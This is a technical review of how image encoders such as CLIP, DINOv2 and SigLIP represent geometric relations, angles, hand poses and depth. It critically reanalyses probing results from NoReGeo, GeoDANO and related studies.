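Wen and colleagues generated two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs by starting from noise and matching the original's Gram matrices, as in style transfer. The task was to pick the odd one out of the three. A network's choice was the picture whose vector lay farthest from the other two. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

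| | Odd one out, accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised pictures | 52.6% |
| ViT-B, labels | 54.8% |
| ViT-B, DINO (predecessor of DINOv2) | 74.9% |
| ViT-B, masked autoencoder | 93.7% |

The stylised network did worse than the ordinary one, although its cue-conflict score was much higher. Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to treat scrambled pictures as separate classes. Its accuracy on the odd-one-out task rose to 98.6%, but it was no better than before at classifying stylised pictures. When stylised pictures were added to the training, it improved at classifying those too, with no loss on the odd-one-out task. Evidently a network can learn to notice arrangement without learning to ignore texture, and can also learn to do both.

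The two tests give different results for masked autoencoders. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the masked autoencoder beat people, but Doshi and colleagues judge that reconstructing hidden pixels is not enough to produce the switch from pieces to whole objects. To find the odd one out, a network only has to detect that one picture differs from the other two, and any trace left by the scrambling program is enough. To solve an anagram, it has to connect each arrangement with the right animal. Wen and colleagues also found that they could still read a patch's position from the masked autoencoder's late layers, which was much harder in a supervised transformer. Retaining the positions may be necessary for solving anagrams but not sufficient.

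### Naming an animal is not measuring an angle

Because most of the 16 pieces move between an anagram's two arrangements, and the result is another species, an encoder could solve all 72 pairs without recording any angle accurately. Recognising an elephant requires only a rough layout of trunk, head and legs, so a good classifier should ignore a ten-degree swing of the trunk, whereas a shift of a single degree can change whether two lines are parallel.

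Some evidence suggests that CLIP's vectors reflect regularity in simple figures. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, compared networks with people on 11 quadrilaterals, from a square to irregular shapes without right angles or parallel sides. They measured how different two shapes look to people by how easily people spotted an odd shape among others, and compared this with the distances between the networks' vectors. The correlation was close to 0.9 for the best networks and 0.68 for a model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides. A CLIP encoder trained on LAION-2B was among the networks whose distances resembled the human pattern.

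That result concerns which of 11 shapes look alike, and a network can reproduce the pattern of similarities even if its vector doesn't encode the size of any angle. Pajot and colleagues also chose, for each network, the layer that agreed best with people. For transformers trained on image-text pairs, that layer was in the middle of the network, well before the pooled embedding that CLIP compares with captions.

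## Probing CLIP on geometry diagrams drawn with lines or with dots only

The claim that CLIP relies on global shape cues in geometry diagrams comes from linear probes in the NoReGeo paper. Abdullaeva and colleagues built the NoReGeo benchmark to test whether models can judge simple geometric relations directly, without working through a proof or an equation. Its 2,500 problems fall into 25 kinds, about 100 of each. Eleven kinds are multiple choice, such as whether lines AB and CD are parallel. Nearly all the others ask for a number or a pair of coordinates, such as the area of a triangle or the point where two lines cross.

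Every problem comes in three forms. The text form lists each point's coordinates, which are whole numbers from −20 to 20. The complete figure shows the labelled points and the lines that connect them. The dotted picture shows only the labelled points, so the question has to specify which points belong together.

### What people and language models scored

Abdullaeva and colleagues tested more than 45 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The models had to answer immediately in a fixed format, and any other output counted as wrong. Crowd workers solved the same problems using only the dotted pictures. They had ten minutes for every ten problems, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. Voting raises the score. For example, if three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

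In the paper's main comparison, people score 74.5%, the best proprietary model about 65%, and the best open model with image input, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, about 55%. These figures cover only part of the benchmark. The 74.5% is exactly the average of people's scores in three categories: comparing areas, collinear points and symmetric shapes. In the same three categories, Phi-3.5-Vision averages 55.5% on dotted pictures but 83% on complete figures.

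Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, shows how much the lines matter.

| Multiple-choice category | People, dotted | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dotted | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing areas | 81.5% | 40.5% | 66.5% |
| Collinear points | 70% | 51% | 100% |
| Symmetric shapes | 72% | 47% | 99% |
| Diameters of a circle | 88% | 52% | 100% |
| Parallel lines, perpendicular lines, right angles | 92% | 48% | 63% |
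| Median, altitude or bisector | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| Triangles in a semicircle | 81% | 43% | 99% |
| Points symmetric about a line | 94% | 50% | 62% |

With complete figures, the model beats the human scores in five of the eight categories, although people never saw those figures. Parallel and perpendicular lines remain hard. The average across all models for that category was 49% to 52% in each of the three forms, about what guessing would give.

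Some of the other scores look unreliable. People scored 0% on a category that asks for intersection points and segment lengths, yet 78.5% on questions about inscribed and circumscribed circles. The zero may come from the answer format or the scoring. In the paper's main table, LLaVA-Mini's 13 scores on complete figures are also identical to Qwen2.5-7B's scores on text alone. At least one of those rows must be a copying mistake.

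### A probe on all 50 tokens

The probing experiment uses eight yes-or-no tasks:

- whether three points are collinear
- whether a segment is a diameter of a circle
- whether a triangle fits in a semicircle
- whether two lines are parallel
- whether two lines are perpendicular
- whether an angle is a right angle
- whether a polygon is symmetric
- whether two points mirror each other in a line

Abdullaeva and colleagues generated 10,000 training pictures for each task and trained some probes on one task and others on all 80,000 pictures together.

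The probe joins all 50 output tokens of CLIP ViT-B/32 into one vector $h$ of 38,400 numbers. One linear layer reduces this vector to 768 numbers, and a second turns those into a score for "yes" and a score for "no". Although it has two layers, the probe is still linear, because the paper describes no non-linear step between them:

$$W_2(W_1h+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)h+(W_2b_1+b_2).$$

The pooled embedding plays no part in this, so a high score doesn't mean that a caption could match the relation.

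Training lasted only two passes through the pictures, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A frozen probe might do better with more training, so its scores are best read as minimums. The probe also receives no question, so one trained on all eight tasks has to work out from the picture alone whether "yes" means parallel or perpendicular.

### Each probe does well only on the kind of drawing it trained on

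Each probe was trained in one of four set-ups and scored on both kinds of drawing. The table gives the average accuracy of the jointly trained probes over the eight tasks.

| Encoder | Training pictures | Tested on complete figures | Tested on dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | complete figures | 97.4% | 58.6% |
| Frozen | complete figures | 92.6% | 61.4% |
| Fine-tuned | dots | 56.6% | 83.9% |
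| Frozen | dots | 49.2% | 72.9% |

The first and third rows together show that a probe fitted to one style of drawing mostly fails on the other. Abdullaeva and colleagues say that the drop from 97% to 58% in the first row shows "CLIP's reliance on global shape cues". By the same reasoning, the third row would show that CLIP relies on isolated dots, because the accuracy of a probe trained on dots falls to 57% on complete figures, even though these contain the same labelled points plus the lines.

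The frozen probes also perform very differently from task to task.

| Task | Trained and tested on complete figures | Trained on complete figures, tested on dots | Trained and tested on dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collinear points | 98% | 57% | 92% |
| Diameter | 100% | 54% | 66% |
| Triangle in a semicircle | 96% | 54% | 59% |
| Parallel lines | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| Perpendicular lines | 68% | 66% | 61% |
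| Right angle | 100% | 78% | 84% |
| Symmetric shape | 100% | 49% | 74% |
| Symmetric points | 94% | 53% | 63% |

On parallel and perpendicular lines, the frozen probe scores almost as well when the diagrams show only dots as when they are drawn with lines. The big drops are on tasks where it was close to perfect on complete figures. If the probe had needed the outline of the figure, its scores on parallel and perpendicular lines should have fallen too.

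### How many pictures the test contained

The paper reports a test set of 10,000 pictures per task, but the scores are much more consistent with 100. Every task score is a whole percentage, and all eight averages in the set-up table are exact means of those scores. Rounding the task scores before averaging them would produce the same pattern, but other evidence also suggests 100 pictures.

Several probes seem to give the same answer for every picture. Their accuracy would then be the share of pictures for which that answer is right, and these shares range from 45% to 55%. If a program chose each picture's correct answer at random, shares like these would be normal among 100 pictures, but among 10,000 the share would rarely be more than one point from 50%. The share is 52% on the diameter task, and five of the seven image-reading language models in the paper's main table also scored exactly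 52% on the benchmark's roughly 100 dotted diameter problems. The probes and the language models were probably tested on the same small set.

The size of the test set matters because the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pictures is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

| Score | Margin with 100 pictures per task | Margin with 10,000 per task |
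|---|---|---|
| One task, 50% | ±9.8 points | ±1.0 |
| One task, 68% | ±9.1 | ±0.9 |
| One task, 85% | ±7.0 | ±0.7 |
| Average of eight tasks, 58.6% | ±3.4 | ±0.3 |
| Average of eight tasks, 97.4% | ±1.1 | ±0.1 |

The drop from 97% to 58% is far too large to be chance in either case, and the gap between parallel lines (85%) and perpendicular lines (68%) is probably real too. But with 100 pictures, any single-task score between 40% and 60% could come from guessing. The difference between the frozen and fine-tuned probes on dots, 61.4% against 58.6%, could also be noise. Even a perfect score is uncertain, because a probe with a true accuracy of 97% gets all 100 pictures right about one time in 20.

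### Probes that seem to give one answer to everything

The paper's appendix reports how each single-task probe did on every task. In the table below, the columns are the eight test tasks. The first three rows are for probes trained on complete figures and tested on dots, and the last row is for a probe trained on dots and tested on complete figures.

| Probe trained on | Collinear | Diameter | Semicircle | Parallel | Perpendicular | Right angle | Symmetric shape | Symmetric points |
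|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameters, frozen | 53 | 52 | 49 | 45 | 54 | 55 | 52 | 46 |
| Right angles, frozen | 53 | 52 | 49 | 45 | 54 | 55 | 52 | 46 |
| Symmetric shapes, fine-tuned | 53 | 52 | 49 | 46 | 54 | 55 | 52 | 46 |
| Collinear dots, frozen | 47 | 48 | 51 | 55 | 46 | 45 | 48 | 54 |

The first two probes were trained on unrelated tasks but have identical scores in all eight columns. Each score in the last row is 100 minus the corresponding score in the first row. The most likely explanation is that the first two probes gave one answer to every dotted picture, and the last probe gave the opposite answer to every complete figure.

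A probe's accuracy can fall to chance on dots-only diagrams even if its scores still carry information about the relation. Suppose that on complete figures "yes" pictures score about +2 and "no" pictures about −2, and the probe predicts "yes" above zero. If removing the lines lowers every score by 5, the "yes" pictures score about −3 and the "no" pictures about −7. The probe then predicts "no" every time, and its accuracy falls to about 50%. The two groups are as far apart as before, so moving the threshold to −5 would restore the original predictions.

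An accuracy near 50% could therefore mean either that the relation is missing from the tokens or that the new drawing style has shifted all the scores. Checking how often a "yes" picture scores higher than a "no" picture would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only accuracy.

### Fine-tuning as a reason for the drop

The 97.4% and 58.6% come from an encoder fine-tuned on complete figures, and fine-tuning alone can make a model worse on unfamiliar pictures. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuned encoders with frozen ones on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, starting from CLIP and a self-supervised encoder. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on familiar images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 66% to 59%.

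They explain this with a small linear model. The right answer is $y = x_1 + x_2$, the encoder outputs one feature, $h = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the classifier multiplies it by $v$. In every training example, $x_2 = 0$. If the encoder is frozen, training sets $v = 2$, which is right for all inputs. If the encoder trains too, and $v$ starts at 0.5, then $v$ and the encoder's weight on $x_1$ both grow to 1, which fits the training examples. But training changes the encoder only in the directions that the training examples cover, so the weight on $x_2$ stays at 0.5, and the input (0, 1) now gives 0.5 instead of 1.

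Fine-tuning can explain only a small part of the drop in NoReGeo. The frozen probe fell 31 points, from 92.6% to 61.4%, compared with 39 points for the fine-tuned probe. The frozen probe did better than the fine-tuned one on dots in seven of the eight tasks, which is the direction that Kumar and colleagues would predict.

### Dots need letters, and they are not fragments of an outline

In a complete figure, lines show which points belong together, but in a dotted picture only the letters do. Take four dots labelled A (0, 0), B (6, 0), C (1, 3) and D (4, 3). AB and CD are both horizontal, so they are parallel. If the labels B and C are swapped, AB has the direction (1, 3) and CD the direction (−2, 3), so the lines are no longer parallel, although no dot has moved. If the picture shows the full range from −20 to 20, one unit is less than six pixels wide at CLIP's resolution, so the letters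 are probably small.

A probe could therefore fail on dots because the encoder doesn't record small letters precisely enough, a problem unrelated to shape. The scores don't fit this explanation closely, though. The frozen probe trained and tested on dots scored 92% on whether three points lie on a line and 63% on whether two points mirror each other, and neither task depends on the letters. It scored 84% on parallel lines, where the letters are essential.

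In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether networks can join separate marks into a shape. They replaced the outlines of everyday objects with rows of dots, or with short line segments that follow the outline, and kept between 12% and 100% of these fragments. Fifty people and more than 1,000 networks sorted the pictures into 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. With 35% of the fragments, people were right about half the time. Most networks were barely above chance, even after the researchers fitted a linear classifier to pictures with the same level of fragmentation.

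Training set size mattered more than architecture, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and accuracy. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy, and CLIP was trained on far fewer, 400 million. Both people and networks did better on diagrams drawn with line segments than on those drawn with dots.

This is better evidence than NoReGeo's that networks can struggle when an outline breaks up, but it concerns recognising a pan or a cup from a row of marks along its edge. A dotted triangle in NoReGeo has only three marks, one at each corner, and none along the sides.

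### Right angles at 100%, perpendicular lines at 68%

Two of the tasks test the same relation, since angle ABC is a right angle when BA and BC are perpendicular. But the frozen probe on complete figures was correct on every right-angle picture and on only 68% of the perpendicular ones.

Textbook diagrams usually mark a right angle with a small square in the corner. The paper doesn't say whether its complete figures include this mark, but if they do, the probe only has to detect it. The transfer results make it plausible that the right-angle probe used some such feature. On complete figures of perpendicular lines, it scored 54%, the same as always giving one answer, and it was at or near that level on the other tasks too. A probe that had picked up the size of the angle should have transferred at least partly.

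But marks can't be the whole explanation, because the frozen probe still scored 84% on right angles and 61% on perpendicular lines when the pictures showed only labelled points. The two sides of a right angle meet at a point, so the evidence is in one part of the picture. Perpendicular segments may be far apart, and then the encoder has to combine information from distant tokens. The probe's perfect score on right angles in the line drawings could come from local shape, whether it used a mark or the corner itself.

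### Transfer between tasks

Abdullaeva and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one relation works for another, and they conclude that skills transfer within families of related tasks. The paper's text gives 86% for probes trained on parallel lines and tested on right angles. In the full results, however, the highest score for that pairing is 81%, and the 86% comes from a probe trained on perpendicular lines and tested on parallel ones.

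| Trained on | Tested on | Drawings | Fine-tuned | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collinear points | Diameters | complete | 100% | 73% |
| Collinear points | Triangles in a semicircle | complete | 95% | 69% |
| Perpendicular lines | Right angles | complete | 71% | 59% |
| Triangles in a semicircle | Symmetric shapes | complete | 68% | 90% |
| Perpendicular lines | Parallel lines | dots | 90% | 85% |
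| Parallel lines | Perpendicular lines | dots | 75% | 66% |

The first two rows have a geometric explanation. A chord is a diameter exactly when the centre of the circle lies on it, and a triangle fits in a semicircle when one of its sides is a diameter. Both properties depend on whether a point lies on a line, so a probe trained on collinear points can recognise both if it detects a line running through a labelled point. This feature is also local, visible in the small region around the point.

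The last two rows don't make geometric sense. Two lines can't be both parallel and perpendicular, so a probe that detects perpendicular lines should output "no" for every parallel pair and score near 50%. Instead, the probe trained on perpendicular dots output "yes" for most of the parallel pairs and "no" for most of the others. It scored higher on this test than on its own task, where the fine-tuned version scored 75% and the frozen one 68%.

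The "yes" pictures of both tasks must therefore share something that the "no" pictures lack. It could come from the program that drew them. If the program made its "yes" pictures by turning a segment 90 degrees or sliding it sideways, they would all contain two segments of equal length. It could also be a more general regularity in the layout of the points, similar to what Pajot and colleagues found in how people and networks compare quadrilaterals. In either case, the probe's score on perpendicular lines doesn't measure perpendicularity. The frozen version of this transfer scored 49% on complete figures, so the problem is clearest for the dotted pictures.

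### What the frozen scores support

The frozen probe's 85% on parallel lines in complete figures is some evidence that CLIP's tokens combine information from different places. Imagine that each token described only its own square of the picture, and that every segment was either horizontal (H) or vertical (V). The probe adds up contributions from the tokens, so its score would be $f(AB) + g(CD)$, with "yes" above zero. To recognise parallel lines, it would need

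$$f(H)+g(H)>0,\quad f(V)+g(V)>0,\quad f(H)+g(V)<0,\quad f(V)+g(H)<0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $f(H)+f(V)+g(H)+g(V)>0$, and adding the last two gives $f(H)+f(V)+g(H)+g(V)<0$, so no weights can satisfy all four. The probe can succeed only if the embedding already encodes a relation between the two segments.

This argument assumes that the "yes" and "no" pictures differ in nothing else. If parallel segments mostly ran along the grid and the others didn't, the probe could score each segment separately and add up the results. The odd transfer from perpendicular to parallel lines shows that such shortcuts are a real possibility in these pictures.

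A high score doesn't require an exact angle either. Suppose the angle between non-parallel lines is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 degrees. A probe that could only tell whether the angle was below ten degrees would mistake 11% of those pairs for parallel ones. If half the pictures show parallel lines, it would be right about 94% of the time. Abdullaeva and colleagues don't say how many of their "no" pictures show lines that are almost parallel.

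They conclude that a linear probe on a frozen encoder solves the tasks almost perfectly. On complete figures, that is true of five of the eight tasks, where the probe scored at least 96%, and nearly true of symmetric points (94%), but not of parallel or perpendicular lines. Fine-tuning the encoder on 80,000 diagrams raised the score on perpendicular lines from 68% to 93%, but only the 68% describes CLIP as OpenAI released it. The paper also gives no scores for the same probe on an encoder with random weights, so it's unclear how much of the 92.6% comes from CLIP's training on captions.

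Testing whether CLIP depends on global shape would require drawings that share a style and differ only in how complete the outline is. For example, an experimenter could keep the labelled points, open increasingly wide gaps in the lines, and train the probe on a mixture of all the versions. If accuracy still fell as the gaps widened, an unfamiliar drawing style couldn't be the reason. Each of the paper's four set-ups trains the probe on only one kind of drawing.

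## Probing image encoders for angles and other measured quantities

A probe can answer a yes-or-no question about two lines by telling small angles from large ones, so its success shows little about how finely the encoder records the angle between them. Asking for the size of the angle is a stricter test. *GeoDANO* (Cho, Qin and colleagues, 2025) applies such a test, and four easier ones, to several widely used encoders.

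### Five diagram tasks

They drew the diagrams with the software behind AlphaGeometry, a system for solving olympiad geometry problems, and varied the fonts, colours, line widths and orientation. The five tasks were to:

- name the object in the diagram (segment, triangle, square or pentagon)
- count how many of four points lie on a circle
- decide whether lines AB and BC are perpendicular, collinear or neither
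- decide whether the quadrilateral ABCD is a trapezoid, a parallelogram or a rectangle
- choose the size of angle ABC from 13 values, 15° to 75° in steps of 5°

Each task had 50,000 pictures for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The probe was a single linear layer on a frozen encoder, trained for 50 passes over the training pictures. The NoReGeo probes had a fifth as many pictures per task and trained for two passes.

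| Encoder | Object | Points on a circle | Two lines | Quadrilateral | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 99.1% | 86.6% | 85.2% | 64.8% |
| SigLIP | 100% | 99.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 76.9% |
| DINOv2 | 100% | 98.0% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 22.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 100% | 99.2% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 61.8% |

In the first and last columns, OpenCLIP named every object but got a third of the angles wrong, which fits Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the encoders recognise shapes well but fail to recognise angles. But guessing would be right on only one angle in 13 (8%), and neighbouring answers differ by just 5°, so the probe has to be within 2.5° of the truth. If its errors follow a bell curve, OpenCLIP's 65% accuracy corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3°, SigLIP's 77% to about 2° and DINOv2's 22% to about 12°.

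The other columns don't fit the description. All four encoders get at least 98% on whether a point lies on a circle, which is an exact relation. The points off the circle may lie well away from it, and one small region of the picture is enough to see whether a dot is on the curve. OpenCLIP gets 15% of the quadrilaterals wrong, even though telling a trapezoid from a parallelogram is a question about shape. The scores seem to depend mostly on how different the possible answers look.

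DINOv2's 22% isn't a side effect of turning an angle into 13 classes. Suppose some weighted sum $t$ of the encoder's output equals the angle. A linear probe can then give the class for angle $\theta_k$ the score

$$\theta_k t - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_k^2,$$

which is highest for the $\theta_k$ nearest to $t$. Either DINOv2's output contains no such sum for these drawings, or the training didn't find it.

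A probe with 50,000 labelled examples can also find a property that barely affects which pictures get similar embeddings. *Geoclidean* (Hsu, Wu and Goodman, 2022) tested for similarity by showing people five examples of a figure, such as a pair of parallel lines, and asking which new drawings were of the same kind. When the wrong drawings came from a closely related concept, people sorted 95% correctly for parallel lines and 72% for right-angled triangles. Features from four networks trained on ImageNet, which did not include CLIP, supported this kind of generalisation much less well.

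### What captions about angles add

Cho and colleagues then made GeoCLIP by fine-tuning an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 with CLIP's own loss on 200,000 captioned synthetic diagrams. The model takes images 336 pixels wide. They kept only four kinds of geometric statement in the captions: points lying on one circle, perpendicular lines, angle sizes and lengths. They removed properties that a picture can't show by itself, such as equal lengths without a mark. They also removed collinear points and parallel lines, which occur so often that they could crowd out the other properties.

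| Encoder | Two lines | Quadrilateral | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 86.6% | 85.2% | 64.8% |
| GeoCLIP, unfiltered captions | 88.3% | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| GeoCLIP, 2,000 pairs | 94.7% | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| GeoCLIP, 200,000 pairs | 96.1% | 96.0% | 78.6% |

Training on unfiltered captions hardly helped, although they also contained the angles. This would be expected from a contrastive loss, because when a caption lists a dozen properties, the encoder can match it to its image using the easiest one and ignore the angle. With filtered captions, 2,000 pairs produced most of the gain on angles. On the two tasks where OpenCLIP was already close to perfect, GeoCLIP's scores changed by less than a point.

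Cho and colleagues warn that the comparison may be "unfair", because GeoCLIP's training diagrams resemble those in the test. SigLIP was not trained on those diagrams, yet it scores less than two points lower on angles. Cho and colleagues also trained three self-supervised methods on the same diagrams, and these scored between 9% and 13% on angles, close to guessing. Unlike GeoCLIP, these methods did not start from OpenCLIP's weights, so their low scores may be due as much to a poor starting point as to the lack of captions.

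GeoCLIP's gains didn't carry over to other drawing styles. Cho and colleagues redrew textbook diagrams in the style of their synthetic ones, then ranked each copy among other diagrams by how close its vector was to the original's. On one textbook collection, the copy's average rank was 51 with OpenCLIP and 89 with GeoCLIP, so the fine-tuning had made matching across styles worse. The average rank improved to 13 only after they fine-tuned GeoCLIP again on pairs of diagrams showing the same figure in both styles.

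### Reading joint angles from photographs of hands

Shkolnikov (2026) probed encoders for continuous quantities in photographs. The main test used 8,000 pictures of hands, 6,400 of them for training, and the targets were the average bend of each of the five fingers in degrees. The probe averages the encoder's tokens into one vector $h$ and predicts the five angles by ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights:

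$$\min_{W,b}\;\sum_i \lVert y_i - Wh_i - b\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

With about 6,000 parameters, the probe on SigLIP 2 was off by 6.1° on average, and the one on CLIP by 6.2°. When Shkolnikov gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, three worked examples and asked it to state the angles in text, its answers were off by 20.0°. This threefold gap overstates how much accuracy is lost when the model answers in text, because the figures come from different models. A probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal vectors was off by 7.3°.

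Across pictures, the bend of the four fingers has a standard deviation of 13° to 16°, and the bend of the thumb has one of 5°. If the angles roughly follow a bell curve, always guessing the mean would give an average error of only 9° to 11°. The probes have clearly smaller errors than this baseline, and the text answers have errors about twice as large as it.

Shkolnikov's main measure takes this baseline into account. If $\hat y_i$ are the predictions and $\bar y$ is the average, then

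$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than the average. Five encoders scored between 0.547 and 0.559 on hands: SigLIP 2, DINOv3 (the successor of DINOv2), CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT. A vision transformer and a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet's labels scored 0.38 and 0.41.

The tie among the five doesn't extend to other targets.

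| Encoder | Hand joints | Direction of gaze | Head pose | Head pose, learned weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.556 | 0.787 | 0.607 | 0.838 |
| DINOv2 | 0.523 | 0.582 | 0.532 | 0.892 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.559 | 0.546 | 0.455 | 0.787 |
| CLIP | 0.551 | 0.557 | – | – |

The probe in the last column learns how much weight to give each patch token instead of averaging them all equally. The gain is large because a face fills only part of these pictures, so an equal average dilutes it with background. Shkolnikov used the test pictures to decide when to stop training these probes, which inflates their scores somewhat, but probably not by as much as 0.3.

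### Why diagrams and hands rank the encoders differently

CLIP-style encoders are far ahead of DINOv2 at measuring angles in diagrams, but only slightly ahead at measuring them in hands. The two studies also seem to disagree about whether CLIP itself can measure angles, since one reports that it "fails" and the other that it succeeds.

The second disagreement comes mostly from differences in scoring. A probe with an average error of 6° would be within 2.5° of the true angle only about a quarter of the time, so Shkolnikov's hand probe would score lower on Cho and colleagues' measure than OpenCLIP did on diagrams. If anything, CLIP encodes angles more precisely in diagrams than in images of hands.

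A probe can also predict hand pose partly from easier clues. Fingers tend to bend together, so a probe that recognised only a fist, a pointing hand and a flat hand would predict much of the variation in joint angles. In a randomly generated diagram, the object's category doesn't help predict the size of angle ABC.

The choice of features probably matters less. Shkolnikov tried several layers of each encoder and kept the best, while Cho and colleagues attached their probe to the encoder's output and didn't specify which tokens it reads. But on hands, DINOv2 scored only 0.013 lower at its last layer than at its best.

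The remaining possible explanation is the training images. CLIP and SigLIP learned from web images, which probably include many diagrams and much printed text, and captions often repeat the text in a picture. A probe for angle ABC has to find three small letters among the diagram's lines. The test diagrams may also contain printed symbols, since Cho and colleagues made sure that GeoCLIP's training diagrams, drawn with the same program, showed marks such as the right-angle sign. Some evidence suggests that self-supervised encoders capture print less well. In *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026) connected encoders of the same size to a language model and asked it about text in photographs. The model scored 51.6 with SigLIP 2 and 42.7 with DINOv3. However, DINOv2 scored 85% on the two-lines task, which also depends on the letters, so trouble with print can't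 be the whole reason for its 22% on angles.

### Which layers carry the geometry

An encoder can compute a geometric quantity in its middle layers that is harder to read from its last layer. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tracked several geometric quantities across layers using synthetic pictures of two flat surfaces that meet in a ridge or a valley. A texture of random dots covers the surfaces, and the only clue to their tilt is how the dots shrink and flatten.

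They varied the optical slant (the tilt relative to the line of sight), the field of view (how wide an angle the picture covers) and whether the surfaces form a ridge or a valley. The physical slant then follows from

$$\text{physical slant} = \text{optical slant} \mp \frac{\text{field of view}}{4},$$

with minus for a ridge and plus for a valley. At an optical slant of 40° and a field of view of 40°, a ridge has a physical slant of 30° and a valley one of 50°.

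| Layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's image encoder | Field of view ($R^2$) | Physical slant ($R^2$) | Ridge or valley (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.47 | 0.33 | 69% |
| Best, around layer 18 of 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 99.5% |
| Last | 0.84 | 0.77 | 96% |

Optical slant was easy to decode everywhere, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 from the first layer on, which corresponds to an error of about one degree over the range tested. CLIP's ViT-L/14, the image encoder of LLaVA 1.5, showed a similar pattern and reached an $R^2$ of 0.997 for optical slant and 0.92 for field of view, and 99% accuracy for ridge or valley.

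The probe could have reached its physical-slant scores without measuring the physical slant of any single picture. The average errors that Zhang and colleagues report fit their $R^2$ values only if ridges and valleys have slants of opposite sign. With slants signed this way, a rule that perfectly distinguished ridges from valleys and predicted the average slant for each would have an $R^2$ of about 0.93, which is higher than CLIP's best score of 0.905.

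The late decline also appears in other encoders, though its size varies. On hands, CLIP's $R^2$ rose from 0.13 at the first layer to 0.551 at layer 20, then fell slightly to 0.535 by the last layer. In a vision transformer trained on labels, *From Edges to Depth* (2026) found that outlines were easiest to read at layers 5 and 6 and distance from the camera at layer 8, and that the readability of both dropped sharply at layer 12, the last. *Sophon* (2026) reports that the direction from one object to another was most readable in layers 11 to 20 of DINOv2 and SigLIP, at about 85%, as good as CLIP's best.

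One explanation is that CLIP's loss depends only on the class token, which last draws on the patch tokens inside the final layer. No later step uses that layer's output patch tokens, so the loss doesn't depend on what they contain. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also have training objectives that act on the patches. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that depth became more predictable with every deeper layer of DINOv3. However, that study fitted a separate regression to each photograph, so it measured how easily each layer's tokens can be fitted to a depth map. A single probe for all photographs might show a different trend.

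A probe on CLIP's last-layer tokens, like those in the NoReGeo experiment, may therefore underestimate what the encoder computed on the way.

### Depth and the direction of surfaces

Depth probes predict the distance from the camera to the surface in each patch, so they test the patch tokens rather than the pooled embedding. Zhu and colleagues compared frozen encoders of the same size on NYUv2, a collection of indoor photographs with measured depth.

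| Encoder | Trained on | Depth error | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | captions | 0.641 | 78.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | captions, with extra objectives for patches | 0.512 | 78.2% |
| PEspatial | PEcore, retrained for spatial detail | 0.389 | – |
| DINOv3 | images only | 0.373 | – |
| EUPE | outputs of PEcore, DINOv3 and a third encoder | 0.391 | 79.7% |

The comparison doesn't include OpenAI's CLIP, but it does include PEcore, which learned from captions with a similar contrastive loss. PEcore's depth error is 70% higher than DINOv3's. Even a PEcore with 1.9 billion parameters had an error of 0.590, well above that of the small DINOv3 in the table.

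Much of the missing depth information seems to be in PEcore's earlier layers. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that contrastive training on captions alone produces features good enough for depth estimation in the middle of the network but not at its output. According to Zhu and colleagues, PEspatial learned to reproduce those middle-layer features, which would explain its much lower error. *DINOv3* (2025) instead describes PEspatial as trained to imitate SAM 2, a model that outlines objects, so some of the improvement may come from SAM 2. *SPACE-CLIP* (2026) trained a depth estimator on CLIP's frozen image encoder and got the lowest average error with middle layers.

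Zhu and colleagues trained their encoder, EUPE, to imitate both kinds of encoder, and it nearly matches each kind on the tasks that kind does best. A network of this size can therefore match captions well and still record depth in its patch tokens, so learning from captions doesn't have to lead to poor depth scores.

A surface normal is the direction a surface faces at a given point, so predicting it is closer to measuring an angle. *MuM* (2025) trained a non-linear probe to predict normals on the same indoor photographs. DINOv3 did better than CroCo v2, a masked autoencoder, and the paper's own encoder, also called MuM. All four encoders learned without captions, so this ranking doesn't show how CLIP would compare.

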